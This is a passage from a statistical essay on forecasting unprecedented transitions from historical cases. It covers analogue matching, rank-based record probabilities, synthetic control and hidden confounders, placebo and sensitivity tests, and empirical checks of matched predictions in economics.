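1 − (1 − α^D)^L

For this to reach 95 percent, the number of past states must be at least

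L = log 0.05 / log(1 − α^D) ≈ 3 / α^D

If one pair of cases in ten is close on each trait, a forecaster needs about 30 past cases to find a close match on one trait, 3,000 for three traits and 30 billion for ten. Even if half of all pairs are close on each trait, matching on ten traits takes about 3,000 cases. *Contraction versus Recurrence* (2026) cites van den Dool's estimate that finding a match for the weather across the whole hemisphere, to within the accuracy of observations, would take a record of about 10^30 years, far longer than the universe's age of about 10^10 years.

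The nearest case also stands out less as the number of dimensions grows. Platzer and colleagues' formulas imply that, in a long record with one dimension, the tenth-best match is on average ten times as far from the target as the best one. With ten dimensions, it is only about 1.3 times as far. Weighting cases by distance then makes little difference, because they are all about equally far away.

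D is the number of independent dimensions, so traits that move together add less to it than the same number of independent traits would. Forecasters now usually reduce the number of dimensions before searching for a match. They also combine past states, as synthetic control does. The NOAA Climate Prediction Center's *CPC Constructed Analogue (CA) Statistical Model* builds an artificial match as a linear combination of past sea-temperature patterns, described by their five leading components in each of four successive seasons. Weather forecasters can check such simplifications against new outcomes every season, but someone forecasting an unprecedented transition has to drop or merge traits without that check.

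### The chance that the next case sets a record

A pool can still show how often to expect an outcome beyond its range. Under exchangeability, every ordering of the n past outcomes and the target's outcome is equally likely. As *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains, each case is then equally likely to hold any rank. Leaving ties aside, exactly one of the n + 1 cases is the largest, so

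P(target exceeds every past case) = 1/(n + 1)

The target is equally likely to be the smallest. It falls between the lowest and highest past outcomes the rest of the time, with probability

1 − 2/(n + 1) = (n − 1)/(n + 1)

With nine past cases, the target has a 10 percent chance of setting a record high, a 10 percent chance of setting a record low and an 80 percent chance of landing in between. A weighted average of those nine cases will therefore be too low at least one time in ten, whatever the weights. For the range to cover the target 95 percent of the time, the forecaster needs 39 past cases.

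These probabilities don't depend on the shape of the distribution. Kuchibhotla (2020), in *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests*, describes how conformal prediction, which puts an interval around any algorithm's forecast, uses the same property of ranks. Because the forecaster assumes so little, they learn nothing about how far a new record might exceed the old one. With the nine cases, the chance of a new record is 10 percent whether that record would be slightly larger than the old one or a hundred times larger.

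### When the target was chosen for looking unusual

The rule fails if somebody singled out the target because it looked exceptional. Suppose m new technologies appear in a decade, and a forecaster studies only the one with the largest eventual effect. The largest of all n + m cases is equally likely to be any of them, so the chance that the chosen technology beats every past case is

m/(n + m)

Suppose that past and new technologies come from the same distribution, and that we pick whichever of m new technologies will have the largest effect. The chance that its effect exceeds those of all n past cases is m/(n + m). With nine past cases, this is 10 percent for one new technology, 36 percent for five and 69 percent for twenty. Nobody can know the eventual effects in advance, but people do choose technologies by signs of them, such as early investment. If those signs are at all informative,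 the true chance lies between 1/(n + 1), which applies to a technology picked at random, and m/(n + m).

If outcomes have been rising over time, the next case is more likely to set a record. Choosing past cases for their fame makes a record less likely, because the new case must then exceed history's largest transitions.

Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2023), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, allow for a limited departure from exchangeability. Suppose that any given outcome is at most Γ times as likely for the target as for a past case, and at least 1/Γ times as likely. Their reasoning then limits the chance of a record to

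Γ²/(n + Γ²)

With nine cases, the limit is 10 percent if Γ is 1, 31 percent if it is 2 and 50 percent if it is 3. A forecaster can't determine Γ from the past cases, so they have to defend a value or report several.

An interval can also mislead when the relation between traits and outcomes hasn't changed. *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* (Datta, Polson and colleagues, 2025) considers an interval calibrated in one setting and used in another with a different mix of traits. If expensive technologies vary more than cheap ones in how fast they spread, an interval calibrated mostly on cheap technologies will be too narrow for an expensive one, even if price affects the speed of spread in the same way as before.

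### Changing the scale

Measuring outcomes as ratios instead of differences can take a forecast past the ceiling. Suppose one past technology raised an industry's output from 10 to 15 units, another raised a larger industry's output from 100 to 200, and the target industry produces 1,000. The average rise is 52.5 units, which gives a forecast of 1,052.5. As ratios, the two technologies multiplied output by 1.5 and by 2. Averaging the logarithms of these ratios gives a factor of √(1.5 × 2), or about 1.73, and a forecast of about 1,732. This is a rise of 732 units, more than seven times the largest rise among the past cases.

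The ceiling still exists, but it now applies to the ratio, so no average of these two cases can forecast more than a doubling.

Rescaling a trait can also bring the new case back into range. For example, an appliance may cost more than any earlier one but take up a typical share of household income. This improves the comparison if affordability determines how fast appliances spread.

Choosing a scale means assuming that a particular quantity stays stable. In the example, the rises differ by a factor of twenty and the ratios by only a third, which favours ratios. But the target industry is ten times larger than any in the pool, and large industries may grow by smaller percentages. Two cases are too few to rule that out, and the choice of scale changes the forecast by almost 700 units.

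### Splitting the transition into parts

A forecaster can instead look for precedents for each part of the transition. For example, a target at (4, 4) is outside the hull, although neither trait exceeds its past maximum. Compared with case A, a first trait of 4 adds 2 to the effect in case B, and a second trait of 4 adds 4 in case C. Adding both to A's effect gives 1 + 2 + 4 = 7, more than any past outcome. Lin and Eck's forecast for ConocoPhillips likewise added a supply shock to a demand shock.

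The sum is right only if the parts don't interact. No past case had both traits, so the pool has no evidence on whether they do. Under the rule with partly cancelling traits, the answer would be 3.8. Splitting also doesn't help with a part that is itself unprecedented. For the target at (6, 6), the forecaster would still have to guess how each trait's effect changes between 4 and 6.

Errors also build up. If a forecast multiplies five factors, each with an independent error of about 20 percent, the result has an error of about 45 percent. If all five estimates are too high for the same reason, the combined error is much larger. A transition can usually be split into factors in several ways, so a forecaster who wants a particular answer can also choose a split that favors it.

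### Simulated cases and structural models

When no past case closely matches the new one, forecasters can use a theory to simulate additional cases. Platzer and colleagues note that forecasters can search for similar weather in the output of a numerical model instead of in observations, and epidemiologists have used simulated outbreaks as past cases for new diseases. The forecaster runs the model many times with different settings, then gives weight to the runs that resemble the target so far.

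Simulated cases can fill gaps in the pool, but they add no evidence about whether the theory that generated them is right. If the forecaster adds a simulated case at (6, 6), the match is perfect and the target passes the hull test, but the forecast is 10 if the straight line generated the case and 14.5 if the curve did. The hull test should therefore use only real cases. Simulation is more useful for working out what a theory implies when many parts interact, particularly if the forecaster runs several rival theories and reports how much their results differ.

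A structural model uses theory more directly. The forecaster estimates its parameters from past data, then calculates what happens when circumstances change. In 1974 the economist Daniel McFadden used one to predict demand for BART, a new rail system in the San Francisco Bay Area, and economists have applied models of long-run growth to AI in a similar way. Such a forecast can exceed the largest past outcome. But it can be badly wrong if the mechanism changes outside the range of the data, and forecasters can't detect such a change by checking how well the model fits past cases.

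### Testing whether theory carries over better

Andrews and colleagues tested whether economic models predict better in new settings than flexible algorithms that contain no economic theory. They collected data on 44 groups of subjects from 14 papers. Each subject had stated the certain payment they valued as much as a lottery with two possible prizes. The economic models were expected utility theory, in which people weight the value they place on each prize by its probability, and cumulative prospect theory, in which they may also misjudge probabilities and treat losses differently from gains. The algorithms were a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, and kernel regression, which gives the most weight to similar lotteries.

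When Andrews and colleagues trained and tested each method on the same group, both algorithms beat both economic models in 38 of the 44 groups, but prospect theory's error was on average only 1.06 times that of the random forest.

They then trained each method on one group and tested it on another, for every pair of groups. They divided each error by the lowest error that any of the methods achieved when fitted directly to the second group, so a score of 1 means that the transferred method matched the best directly fitted one. Leaving out the top and bottom 5 percent, the scores ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest. If the groups are exchangeable, each range has at least an 81 percent chance of covering the score for a new pair. The two methods did equally well in the easiest transfers, but the random forest had much larger errors in the hardest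 ones.

The difference came mainly from the lotteries. One of the papers offered almost the same 27 lotteries to people in 30 countries. In that set, the methods had indistinguishable ranges of raw error, so theory gave no clear advantage in predicting different people's answers to familiar questions. The economic models did better when the second group faced lotteries unlike those in the training data.

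Andrews and colleagues show why with an invented example. Expected utility theory and a decision tree are both fitted to one observation, that someone values an even chance of $10 or nothing at $3. Each is then used to predict how that person would value a lottery that pays $20 with a probability of 10 percent and $10 otherwise. Expected utility theory predicts about $10.80. The decision tree can only repeat the one value it was fitted to, so it predicts $3, even though the lottery always pays at least $10.

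This result supports using structural models outside the range of past cases and illustrates King and Zeng's warning. Two methods were almost equally accurate on familiar data but had very different errors elsewhere, and ranking them by their accuracy on familiar data gave the wrong order. The advantage of theory was smaller when the methods were trained on three groups instead of one, so a more varied pool can partly make up for the lack of a theory.

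Choices between simple lotteries are also an easy case for theory, because economists have spent decades refining their models of them. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, points to a similar finding that, for cash transfers to poor families, structural models recommended better policies in new places than algorithms did. Liang, who also worked on the lottery study, cautions that researchers need more evidence to know how widely the result applies.

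The lottery study's method could be applied to transitions only with many more examples. Andrews and colleagues note that data from before and after a policy change are unlikely to be exchangeable, so an error measured before the change is a poor guide to the error after it. Their intervals would still work if a forecaster had a set of comparable past changes, each with a forecast made from earlier data and a recorded outcome. The forecaster could then treat each forecast and its outcome as one case and measure how large the errors usually were.

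## Hidden differences between the past cases and the new one

A target well inside the range of past cases can still turn out very differently from all of them if the forecaster hasn't measured everything that matters. Suppose each outcome depends on a measured trait x and a hidden trait u:

y = a + b × x + g × u + noise

Here g is how much the outcome rises for each unit of the hidden trait. If x_T and u_T are the target's values and the weights sum to one, the constant a cancels, and

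actual − forecast = b × (x_T − Σ_j w_j x_j) + g × (u_T − Σ_j w_j u_j) + noise

Perfect matching on the measured trait makes the first term zero. Apart from noise, the error is then

error = g × (u_T − Σ_j w_j u_j)

which is g times the gap between the target's hidden value and the weighted average of the past cases' hidden values. Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller (2010), in *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies*, split the error of a synthetic control into the same three parts.

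In the example with cases A, B and C, synthetic control matched the target at (1, 1) and forecast an effect of 2.5. If g is 1.5 and the hidden gap is 2, the actual effect is 2.5 + 1.5 × 2 = 5.5. The error of 3 is larger than the forecast, even though the match on measured traits is perfect.

As with the mix of skills in the electrification example, adding more past cases of the same kind barely reduces the error. If n equally weighted cases have independent noise with a variance of 4, the expected squared error in estimating the target's expected outcome is 3² + 4/n, which is 10.3 with three cases and 9.01 with 300. A leave-one-out test can also miss the problem, because the past cases will predict one another well if they all have similar hidden values.

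Matching on measured traits also reduces differences in hidden traits that are correlated with them. For example, richer countries tend to have better schools, so matching countries on income also makes their schooling more similar. The formula applies to the hidden difference that remains after matching.

### What a long shared history can reveal

Past outcomes sometimes contain information about traits that nobody measured. Abadie and colleagues use a factor model like the one behind synthetic interventions. With one hidden trait, whose influence g_t can change over time, the outcome of case i at date t is

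y_it = a_t + b_t × x_i + g_t × u_i + noise

If the weighted cases match the target on x, the difference between them and the target at each date before the transition is g_t × (hidden gap) + noise. Suppose the hidden trait is dependence on imported oil, and g_t swings between −1 and 1 as the oil price changes. A hidden gap of 2 would produce differences of up to 2 in either direction. For the paths to stay close, the noise would have to cancel the effect of the hidden gap at nearly every date. If it had a one-in-three chance of doing so at each date, independently of the others, the chance of it happening at every date would be 1 in 243 over five dates and about 1 in 3.5 billion over twenty.

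A close match over a long period is evidence that the hidden traits match as well. Abadie and colleagues prove that the bias has an upper limit, which shrinks towards zero as the record before the change gets longer. In their study of California's 1988 tobacco control programme, a weighted average of other states tracked California's annual cigarette sales from 1970 to 1988 with a typical error of under two packs per person. By 2000, California's annual sales were about 26 packs per person below that weighted average.

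The proof assumes that the weighted cases reproduce the target's earlier outcomes exactly. Ferman and Pinto (2017), in *Revisiting the Synthetic Control Estimator*, show that without an exact fit, some bias can remain however long the record is. A simple case shows why. Suppose the target has a hidden value of 1, and the pool contains one case with a value of 1 and another with a value of 0. All the weight should go to the first. But averaging two cases cancels some of their noise, so the best-fitting weights give some to the second. If the hidden trait's swings have variance V and each case's noise has variance σ², the weight on the first case settles at

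w = (V + σ²) / (V + 2σ²)

When V equals σ², the weight is two-thirds, which leaves a hidden gap of one-third even with an endless record. When the noise is a tenth as large as V, the weight is 0.92 and the gap is 0.08. Ferman and Pinto later studied subtracting each case's average before matching, which *Honest Inference for Synthetic Controls with Imperfect Fit* (2026) describes as a partial remedy.

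### Why one-off transitions rarely have such a history

Records of past transitions are often short. Output figures at ten-year intervals give six observations in about half a century. Weights on a dozen past cases can often reproduce six numbers exactly, whatever the hidden traits are. Abadie warns that a close fit can be spurious when there are few earlier periods, and that a larger pool of cases makes this more likely. He recommends leaving out cases that the analyst suspects have very different hidden traits. Going further back lengthens the record, but the relationships may have changed over that time.

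The histories may also not be comparable, because g_t differs between countries that electrified a century apart. A country with a hidden value of 2 when g_t is 1 moves as much as a country with a hidden value of 1 when g_t is 2, so their paths can match perfectly even though their hidden traits differ.

The most serious difficulty for a forecaster is a trait that starts to matter only after the transition, as rivers do once a country can build hydroelectric dams. For such a trait, g_t is zero at every date before the transition, so g_t × (hidden gap) is also zero, however large the gap. In the A-B-C example, the target could have tracked the weighted cases for a hundred years and the forecast would still be wrong by 3. Abadie and colleagues rule this out by assumption, as does Shen.

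### Trends that match by coincidence

Many series that forecasters care about, such as output per person, drift upwards for decades, so two of them can look closely related even when they are not. Statisticians have long known this problem in regression. Shi, Xi and Xie (2025), in *A Synthetic Business Cycle Approach to Counterfactual Analysis with Nonstationary Macroeconomic Data*, call its equivalent in matching historical cases the spurious synthetic control problem.

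The usual model of a drifting series is a random walk, in which each value equals the previous one plus a random step. The effect of each step is permanent, so two independent walks can follow similar paths for a long time by chance, and the correlation between them doesn't shrink as the record gets longer. Requiring non-negative weights that sum to one doesn't prevent these chance similarities.

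Shi and colleagues therefore separate each series into a trend and a cycle:

1. Predict each value from the same case's values several years earlier. The prediction is the trend, and the error is the cycle.
2. Forecast the target's trend from its own history.
3. Find weights that make the other cases' cycles track the target's cycle.
4. Add the forecast trend to the weighted cycles.

They tested this method on twelve independent simulated random walks. With 50 periods before the treatment date, the method's mean squared error after that date was 15 percent of that of ordinary synthetic control with non-negative weights. With 200 periods, it was 4 percent, and the longer history did not make the ordinary method more accurate.

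Shi and colleagues also tested their method on real data from West Germany before reunification in 1990. Australia and Belgium best matched its long-run trend, while Italy, Japan and Portugal best matched its cycles, so a single set of weights had to mix the two groups. When they pretended reunification happened in 1975, the ordinary synthetic control estimate drifted modestly below actual output per person, while theirs stayed close to it. An earlier version of synthetic control that also matched on traits such as inflation and schooling had passed the same test, which suggests that matching on well-chosen traits can protect against coincidental trends.

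Removing trends has a cost, though. If countries really do share a trend, it is the best evidence of which ones belong together. Liu and Xu (2026), in *The Harmonic Synthetic Control Method*, propose a compromise. They add a smooth component E_t, specific to the target, and choose it together with the weights to minimise

(1/ρ) × Σ_t (y_t − Σ_j w_j y_jt − E_t)² + (1/(1 − ρ)) × Σ_t (E_(t+1) − E_t)²

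plus a penalty on concentrated weights. When ρ is close to 1, changes in E_t are costly, so it stays nearly flat and the weights have to match the target's levels. When ρ is close to 0, E_t absorbs almost the whole difference, and the weights match only changes from one period to the next. The method chooses ρ by cross-validation on the target's own earlier outcomes. The final forecast adds an extrapolation of E_t to the weighted cases.

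Liu and Xu illustrate the choice with two simulated data sets, each with ten past cases and 80 earlier periods. The table gives the typical error over the next 20 periods.

| Method | Shared trend only | Shared and separate trends |
|---|---|---|
| Matching levels | 2.2 | 15.3 |
| Matching changes | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| Harmonic synthetic control | 2.6 | 4.3 |

Harmonic synthetic control came close to the better simple method in both situations, without any input specifying which situation applied. In a larger study with 500 simulations of each setting, a version of it usually had the lowest error when cases had their own trends.

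Liu and Xu also applied harmonic synthetic control to Hong Kong's output per person before and after the 1997 handover to China. In one-year-ahead forecasts within the pre-handover period, its typical error was about $700, compared with $1,100 for the trend-and-cycle method and $3,000 for ordinary synthetic control. But the two newer methods gave very different estimates of what output per person would have been in 2003 without the handover: about $30,000 with harmonic synthetic control and $36,100 with the trend-and-cycle method. The actual figure was about $28,100. Liu and Xu consider the higher estimate implausible, but nobody can observe what would have happened without the handover. They have not yet developed prediction intervals for their method.

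Both methods extend the target's own trend, so they suit a baseline forecast without the transition, but an unprecedented transition may break that trend. Both methods also need many earlier observations and other cases' outcomes for the same dates as the forecast, which a pool of historical transitions seldom provides.

### Placebo tests and negative controls

A forecaster can look for hidden differences by using the method to predict a placebo outcome, which is a known outcome that the transition couldn't have changed, such as one from before it began. Economists have done this with job-training data, using earnings from before the programme. For electrification, the forecaster could weight past cases to match the target country's income and population, then use the same weights to predict its literacy rate in the year before electrification. A large error would reveal a difference that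 income and population don't capture, but a small one would show only that the countries are similar in whatever affects literacy.

The usual placebo test for synthetic control applies the method to other cases instead of other outcomes. Abadie and colleagues ran it on 38 states without a tobacco programme like California's. In California, the mean squared error after 1988 was about 130 times the error before it, a higher ratio than in any of the 38. If the programme had gone to one of these 39 states at random, the chance of picking the one with the highest ratio would have been 1 in 39, or 0.026. This makes ordinary forecasting error an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out some other change that happened only in California at about the same time.

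For some transitions, it is hard to say what a placebo test would be. Abadie asks of German reunification, "France would reunify with whom?" Where a placebo test does make sense, it always takes place in a world without the new transition. Passing it shows that the method worked under the old conditions, but the test will not detect a trait that matters only under the new ones.

A more targeted check is to use a negative control outcome, which is one that the suspected hidden trait affects but the transition doesn't. For instance, studies of older people found that those vaccinated against flu were less likely to die even before flu season began, when protection from flu couldn't explain the difference, so they were probably healthier to start with. A forecaster worried about differences in the quality of government could check how quickly each country built roads before electrification.

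Suppose road building rises by k for each unit of the hidden trait. After matching, the difference in road building is k × (hidden gap), so the error in the main forecast is

error = (g/k) × (difference in road building)

If g is 1.5, k is 0.5 and the target built one unit more road than the weighted past cases, the error is 3. If k is large, finding no difference in road building is good evidence against a gap in this trait. If k is close to zero, the forecaster would find no difference even if the gap were large. The forecaster also has to estimate g, and the past cases contain no evidence about it if they all have the same hidden value.

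A negative control can also be a treatment that shouldn't affect the outcome. If output rose as much in countries that announced electrification and then abandoned it as in countries that completed it, something other than electricity probably caused the growth. If output rose only where the grid was built, the estimates of past effects are more credible, but the target's hidden traits could still make the effect there larger or smaller.

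### Using proxies for the hidden trait

If road building reflects the quality of government, matching on it would close only part of the hidden gap, because a proxy also contains noise. When half of a proxy's variance among past cases is noise, matching on it closes about half of the gap on average. In the A-B-C example, the expected error would fall from 3 to 1.5.

Proxy methods try to correct for the noise. One approach adds a second set of proxies, such as outcomes from cases left out of the pool. The same hidden factors affect both sets, but the errors in one are unrelated to those in the other, so what the sets have in common helps separate the hidden factors from the noise. *Single proxy synthetic control* (Park and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2025) requires only one set. It treats the outcomes of untreated cases as noisy measurements of what the target's outcome would have been without the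 treatment.

This reverses the usual assumption. Ordinary regression treats the target's outcome as a weighted average of other cases plus an error. Park and Tchetgen Tchetgen assume that some function of the other cases' outcomes, such as a weighted average, equals the target's untreated outcome plus an error:

Σ_j w_j y_jt = y_Tt(0) + error

where the error averages zero for any given value of y_Tt(0). With a single proxy, the difference is easy to see. Suppose the target's outcome has a mean of zero and a variance of 4, and the proxy equals that outcome plus independent noise with a variance of 1. Regressing the target on the proxy gives a weight of 4/5, or 0.8, because the noise dilutes the relationship. The reversed assumption gives the correct weight of 4/4, or 1.

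If the corrected forecast is close to the original, the proxies provide no evidence of a large hidden difference. But Park and Tchetgen Tchetgen assume that the relationship between the proxies and the target's untreated outcome is the same after the treatment as before, and a forecaster can check this against data only for the earlier period. In one of their examples, the Panic of 1907, the share prices of 49 trust companies thought to be immune to the panic serve as proxies for two that it hit. Prices for all these companies exist for the same dates. A forecaster using transitions from different centuries has no such simultaneous data, and a proxy that tracked good government in 1900 may not track it now.

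### How strong a hidden trait would have to be

Sensitivity analysis asks how large a hidden difference would have to be to change a conclusion. Rosenbaum bounds, named after the statistician Paul Rosenbaum, apply to matched pairs in which one case had the treatment and the other didn't. The bounds allow a hidden trait to make one member of a pair up to Γ times as likely as the other to get the treatment, in terms of odds. If the treatment has no effect, the chance that the treated member has the better outcome then lies between

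1/(1 + Γ) and Γ/(1 + Γ)

Suppose that in 11 of 12 matched pairs of countries, the one that electrified grew faster. If electrification had no effect on growth and no hidden trait influenced which country electrified (Γ = 1), the chance of a result at least this lopsided would be 0.3 percent. If hidden traits could double the odds that one country in a pair electrified rather than the other (Γ = 2), the chance could be as high as 5.4 percent, and if they could triple those odds (Γ = 3), as high as 16 percent. The finding stays significant at the usual 5 percent threshold even if hidden traits almost double the odds.

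The E-value, which Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced in 2017, does something similar for risk ratios. It is the smallest risk ratio that a hidden confounder would need to have with both the treatment and the outcome, beyond the measured traits, to explain away an observed ratio RR. For a ratio above 1,

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

If countries that electrified were twice as likely as similar countries to double their output within a generation, the risk ratio is 2 and the E-value is 2 + √2, or about 3.4. A confounder that made both electrification and the doubling of output 3.4 times as likely could account for the whole association. A confounder with a weaker effect on one of them could do so only if it made the other more than 3.4 times as likely. For a risk ratio below 1, the analyst takes the reciprocal before calculating the E-value.

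We can't tell from either number whether such a confounder exists. Early observational studies of hormone therapy reported a roughly halved risk of heart disease, which has an E-value of 3.4, but randomised trials didn't confirm the benefit. Both methods also concern only whether the treatment caused the outcomes in past cases. Electrification could have had a real and well-measured effect in every past case and still have a very different effect in the target.

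Working backwards from the error formula is more useful for the forecast itself. Suppose a government would change its plans if the effect in the A-B-C example were above 4 instead of the forecast 2.5. A hidden trait would matter to that decision if g × (hidden gap) exceeded 1.5. On the straight-line rule, each unit of the second measured trait adds 1 to the effect, so a hidden trait with the same influence would need a gap of just over 1.5 units. Such a gap would be unremarkable, since cases A and C are 4 units apart on the second trait. Unless the forecaster has a good reason to rule out a hidden gap that large, the forecast should include effects above 4.

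## The record of matched predictions in economics

Economists have tested matched comparisons in two main ways. Some take a randomised experiment, replace its control group with similar people from ordinary surveys, and check whether the estimated effect is the same. Others forecast outcomes from past cases and compare the forecasts with what happened.

The first kind of test checks only one step of a forecast: whether cases with the same measured traits have the same expected outcome. The comparison cases come from the same years as the treated ones, so the test doesn't show whether a past relationship will hold in the future. It also estimates outcomes without a treatment, while a forecaster usually needs outcomes with it. Failing the test is still a serious warning, because a forecaster faces the same difficulty and several others, but passing it is weaker evidence because the forecast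 could still go wrong at a later step.

### The job-training experiment

In the 1970s, an American programme called National Supported Work offered up to a year of training to people with very poor job prospects. The women were on welfare, and the men were former drug addicts, former offenders or high school dropouts. The organisers assigned people to training at random, so the gap in later earnings between those who were trained and those who were not is a fair estimate of the training's effect. The economist Robert LaLonde (1986) put it at about $886 a year for men and $851 for women.

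LaLonde then set aside the control group and compared the trainees with people from two national surveys. Imbens and Xu (2024) report in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* that men in the experiment had earned about $3,000 in 1975, while men in the two surveys had earned about $14,000 and $19,000. LaLonde also cut the surveys down to four smaller groups that looked more like the trainees.

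He applied seven regression methods to each of the six comparison groups. With the experiment's own controls, all seven methods gave similar answers. With the survey groups, the estimates varied widely and were often large and negative, which would mean that training had made people much poorer. Checking how well each regression fitted the data didn't identify the accurate ones. Models that also predicted who would enrol came somewhat closer on average, but their estimates still varied widely.

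### A close match and a challenge to it

Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba (1999) reanalysed LaLonde's data with propensity-score methods. They wanted two years of pre-programme earnings, so they kept only the men with records for 1974, which left 185 of LaLonde's 297 male trainees. In the experiment, training raised these men's earnings by $1,794, about twice LaLonde's figure for men. A larger share of them had been out of work for a long time, which may explain the difference.

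Dehejia and Wahba discarded survey men who were unlike any trainee and compared the rest with trainees by propensity score. Their estimates came close to the randomized experiment's estimate of $1,794, whereas unadjusted comparisons with the two surveys give effects of −$8,497 and −$15,204.

Jeffrey Smith and Petra Todd challenged this result in papers from 2001 and 2005. They found that the close match depended on which men Dehejia and Wahba had kept. When Smith and Todd matched LaLonde's original sample of men, the estimates no longer agreed with the experiment. Imbens and Xu find the same with newer methods, most of which give negative effects for the original men.

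### Agreement without accuracy

Imbens and Xu reanalysed Dehejia and Wahba's sample with methods ranging from linear regression to machine learning. They also trimmed the data by dropping trainees who had no counterpart in the survey and then pairing each remaining trainee with a similar man from the survey. Trimming changes which trainees the estimate covers, so they recalculated the experimental effect for the trimmed groups.

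| | First survey (CPS) | Second survey (PSID) |
|---|---|---|
| Effect in the experiment | $1,794 | $1,794 |
| Plain comparison with survey men | −$8,497 | −$15,204 |
| Adjusted estimates | All positive, but varied | $4 to $2,420 |
| Effect in the experiment, trimmed group | $1,911 | $306 |
| Adjusted estimates, trimmed group | Centred on about $1,911 | All negative |

The choice of method mattered much less once there was overlap. The methods produced similar estimates with either survey. The estimates from the first survey matched the experiment, while those from the second had the wrong sign, although the trimmed sample was too small to rule out chance.

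Imbens and Xu then ran a placebo test. They used each method to estimate the effect of training on earnings in 1975, before the training began, while matching on the other traits, including 1974 earnings. The true effect is zero, and the experimental data gave an estimate close to that. With the survey men, every method gave a large negative effect, even after trimming. Either the trainees differed from similar survey men in some unmeasured way, or 1975 earnings are an essential trait to match on, which can't be done in the placebo test. The failure therefore doesn't prove that the main estimate is wrong. But without the experiment, nobody could have known that the first survey gave roughly the right answer and the second did not.

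The match on average earnings also hid large errors for particular kinds of trainee. Imbens and Xu estimated the effect separately for each trainee's combination of traits. In the experimental data, the estimates ran from −$236 to $3,817. With the first survey, they ran from −$5,667 to $7,102, and more than a quarter were negative. These errors largely cancelled out in the average, which may be good enough for judging a training programme, but someone forecasting a single transition has no other cases to offset the error.

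A study of Massachusetts lottery players shows the value of better data. It compared the later earnings of people who had won prizes of different sizes, using six years of earnings data from before they won. In Imbens and Xu's reanalysis, these data easily passed a placebo test.

### One natural experiment in 61 countries

The job-training studies tested matching within one country. Dehejia, Pop-Eleches and Samii (2015), in *From Local to Global*, tested whether an effect measured in some countries predicts the effect in another. They used a natural experiment, in which chance, rather than a researcher, assigns people to groups. Many parents want at least one boy and one girl, so parents whose first two children are of the same sex are more likely to have a third. A child's sex is mostly a matter of chance, although some parents in some countries select for boys.

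Dehejia and colleagues used census records to repeat this study in 142 samples, each from one country in one year. The samples cover 61 countries and go back to 1960. On average, having two children of the same sex raised the chance of a third by about 4 percentage points. The effect was close to zero in parts of sub-Saharan Africa and tended to be larger in richer countries. In 128 of the samples, they could also estimate the effect on whether the mother worked.

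They first predicted the effect in each sample from one other sample at a time, adjusting only for traits of individual women. The average error was close to zero when the two countries had similar levels of education or income. For most country-level traits, a difference of one standard deviation was associated with an error of 5 to 10 percentage points, which is larger than the average effect. Physical distance between the countries had no clear relation to the error below about 10,000 kilometres.

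To compare the two kinds of traits, Dehejia and colleagues predicted each sample from all the others in four ways:

- without any traits
- with traits of individuals, such as the mother's age and both parents' education
- with traits of countries, such as income per person and the share of women in work
- with both kinds

Individual and country traits both reduced the error for the chance of a third child, but country traits reduced it much more. For the mother's work, individual traits made almost no difference, while country traits helped considerably. This is partly because the censuses recorded few individual traits, and because one of the country traits, women's participation in work, is closely related to one of the outcomes. The result may not carry over to other subjects, but it shows the risk of matching people or firms carefully while ignoring the society around them.

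### Predicting later samples from earlier ones

Dehejia and colleagues also put the samples in order of time and predicted each year's effects using only samples from earlier years. This comes much closer to real forecasting. They compared four ways to choose the evidence:

1. Average all the earlier samples.
2. Use the one earlier sample that a model picks out as likely to give the smallest error, given its differences from the target in traits.
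3. Use the nearest other country.
4. Use the nearest sample on the map, which may be an earlier one from the same country.

The model's choice had much lower errors than the average of all earlier samples. Its yearly average error ranged from 8 percentage points too high to 5 too low over the whole period. From 1985 onward, by which time 54 samples had accumulated, it stayed between 2 points too high and 3 too low.

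The two geographical rules also became more accurate as samples accumulated, probably because the nearest country was then more often a similar one. Both were less accurate than choosing by traits, especially when there were few samples. Earlier samples from the target country helped a lot, which suggests that they contain information about the country that is not captured in the measured traits.

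Even the later errors are not small compared with the average effect of 4 points, and conditions were favourable, with the same question, the same definitions and large censuses everywhere. A forecaster with a dozen past transitions is in a position similar to the years well before 1985 in Dehejia and colleagues' study, when the errors still varied widely from year to year.

### Biased evidence from home or unbiased evidence from elsewhere

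Pritchett and Sandefur (2015) asked what an official should do if the only good experiments took place in other countries. The official may also have a simple local comparison, such as the earnings of people who did and didn't take a loan, but the two groups probably differ in other ways. They found that the biased local comparison gave smaller errors than the unbiased evidence from other countries, both for small loans to the poor and for class sizes in schools.

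A short calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the true effect varies between countries with variance V, and n other countries have run precise experiments. Using their average in a new country gives an expected squared error of

V × (1 + 1/n)

A precise local comparison with bias b has a squared error of b². If true effects have a standard deviation of 10 points, their variance V is 100, and a prediction from four foreign experiments has an expected squared error of 125, so its typical error is about 11 points. A local estimate that is always 5 points too high is less than half as far off. Running a hundred more experiments abroad would only reduce the typical error of the foreign prediction to about 10 points.

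Pritchett (2021), in *Let's Take the Con Out of Randomized Control Trials in Development*, repeated the comparison for private schools. The raw gap in learning between private and public schools varies widely among developing countries, so the true effect of private schooling, the bias in the raw gap, or both must vary too. Under assumptions he considers plausible, the typical error from relying only on rigorous studies was three times the error from using each country's own raw gap, despite its bias.

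This comparison could favor foreign studies where effects vary little between countries or local estimates are heavily biased. Nobody knows the true effect of private schooling in every country, so the threefold figure depends on the assumptions about bias. Pritchett also tests an average of foreign studies without matching countries on their traits. His result is evidence against using a reference class that ignores context, but it doesn't show that a well-matched one would predict less accurately than local evidence.

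A transition that hasn't happened anywhere has no full local evidence, but there may be partial evidence, such as the output of the first few factories to adopt a new technology. The early adopters are probably unusual, so the evidence is biased, but Pritchett's calculation suggests that it can deserve more weight than a clean estimate from a distant precedent.

### Films and private equity

Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012), in *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, tested reference classes on two kinds of business forecast. In the first, private-equity investors judged an investment, and an outside view based on a class of analogies did better than a view based on a few analogies the investor already knew.

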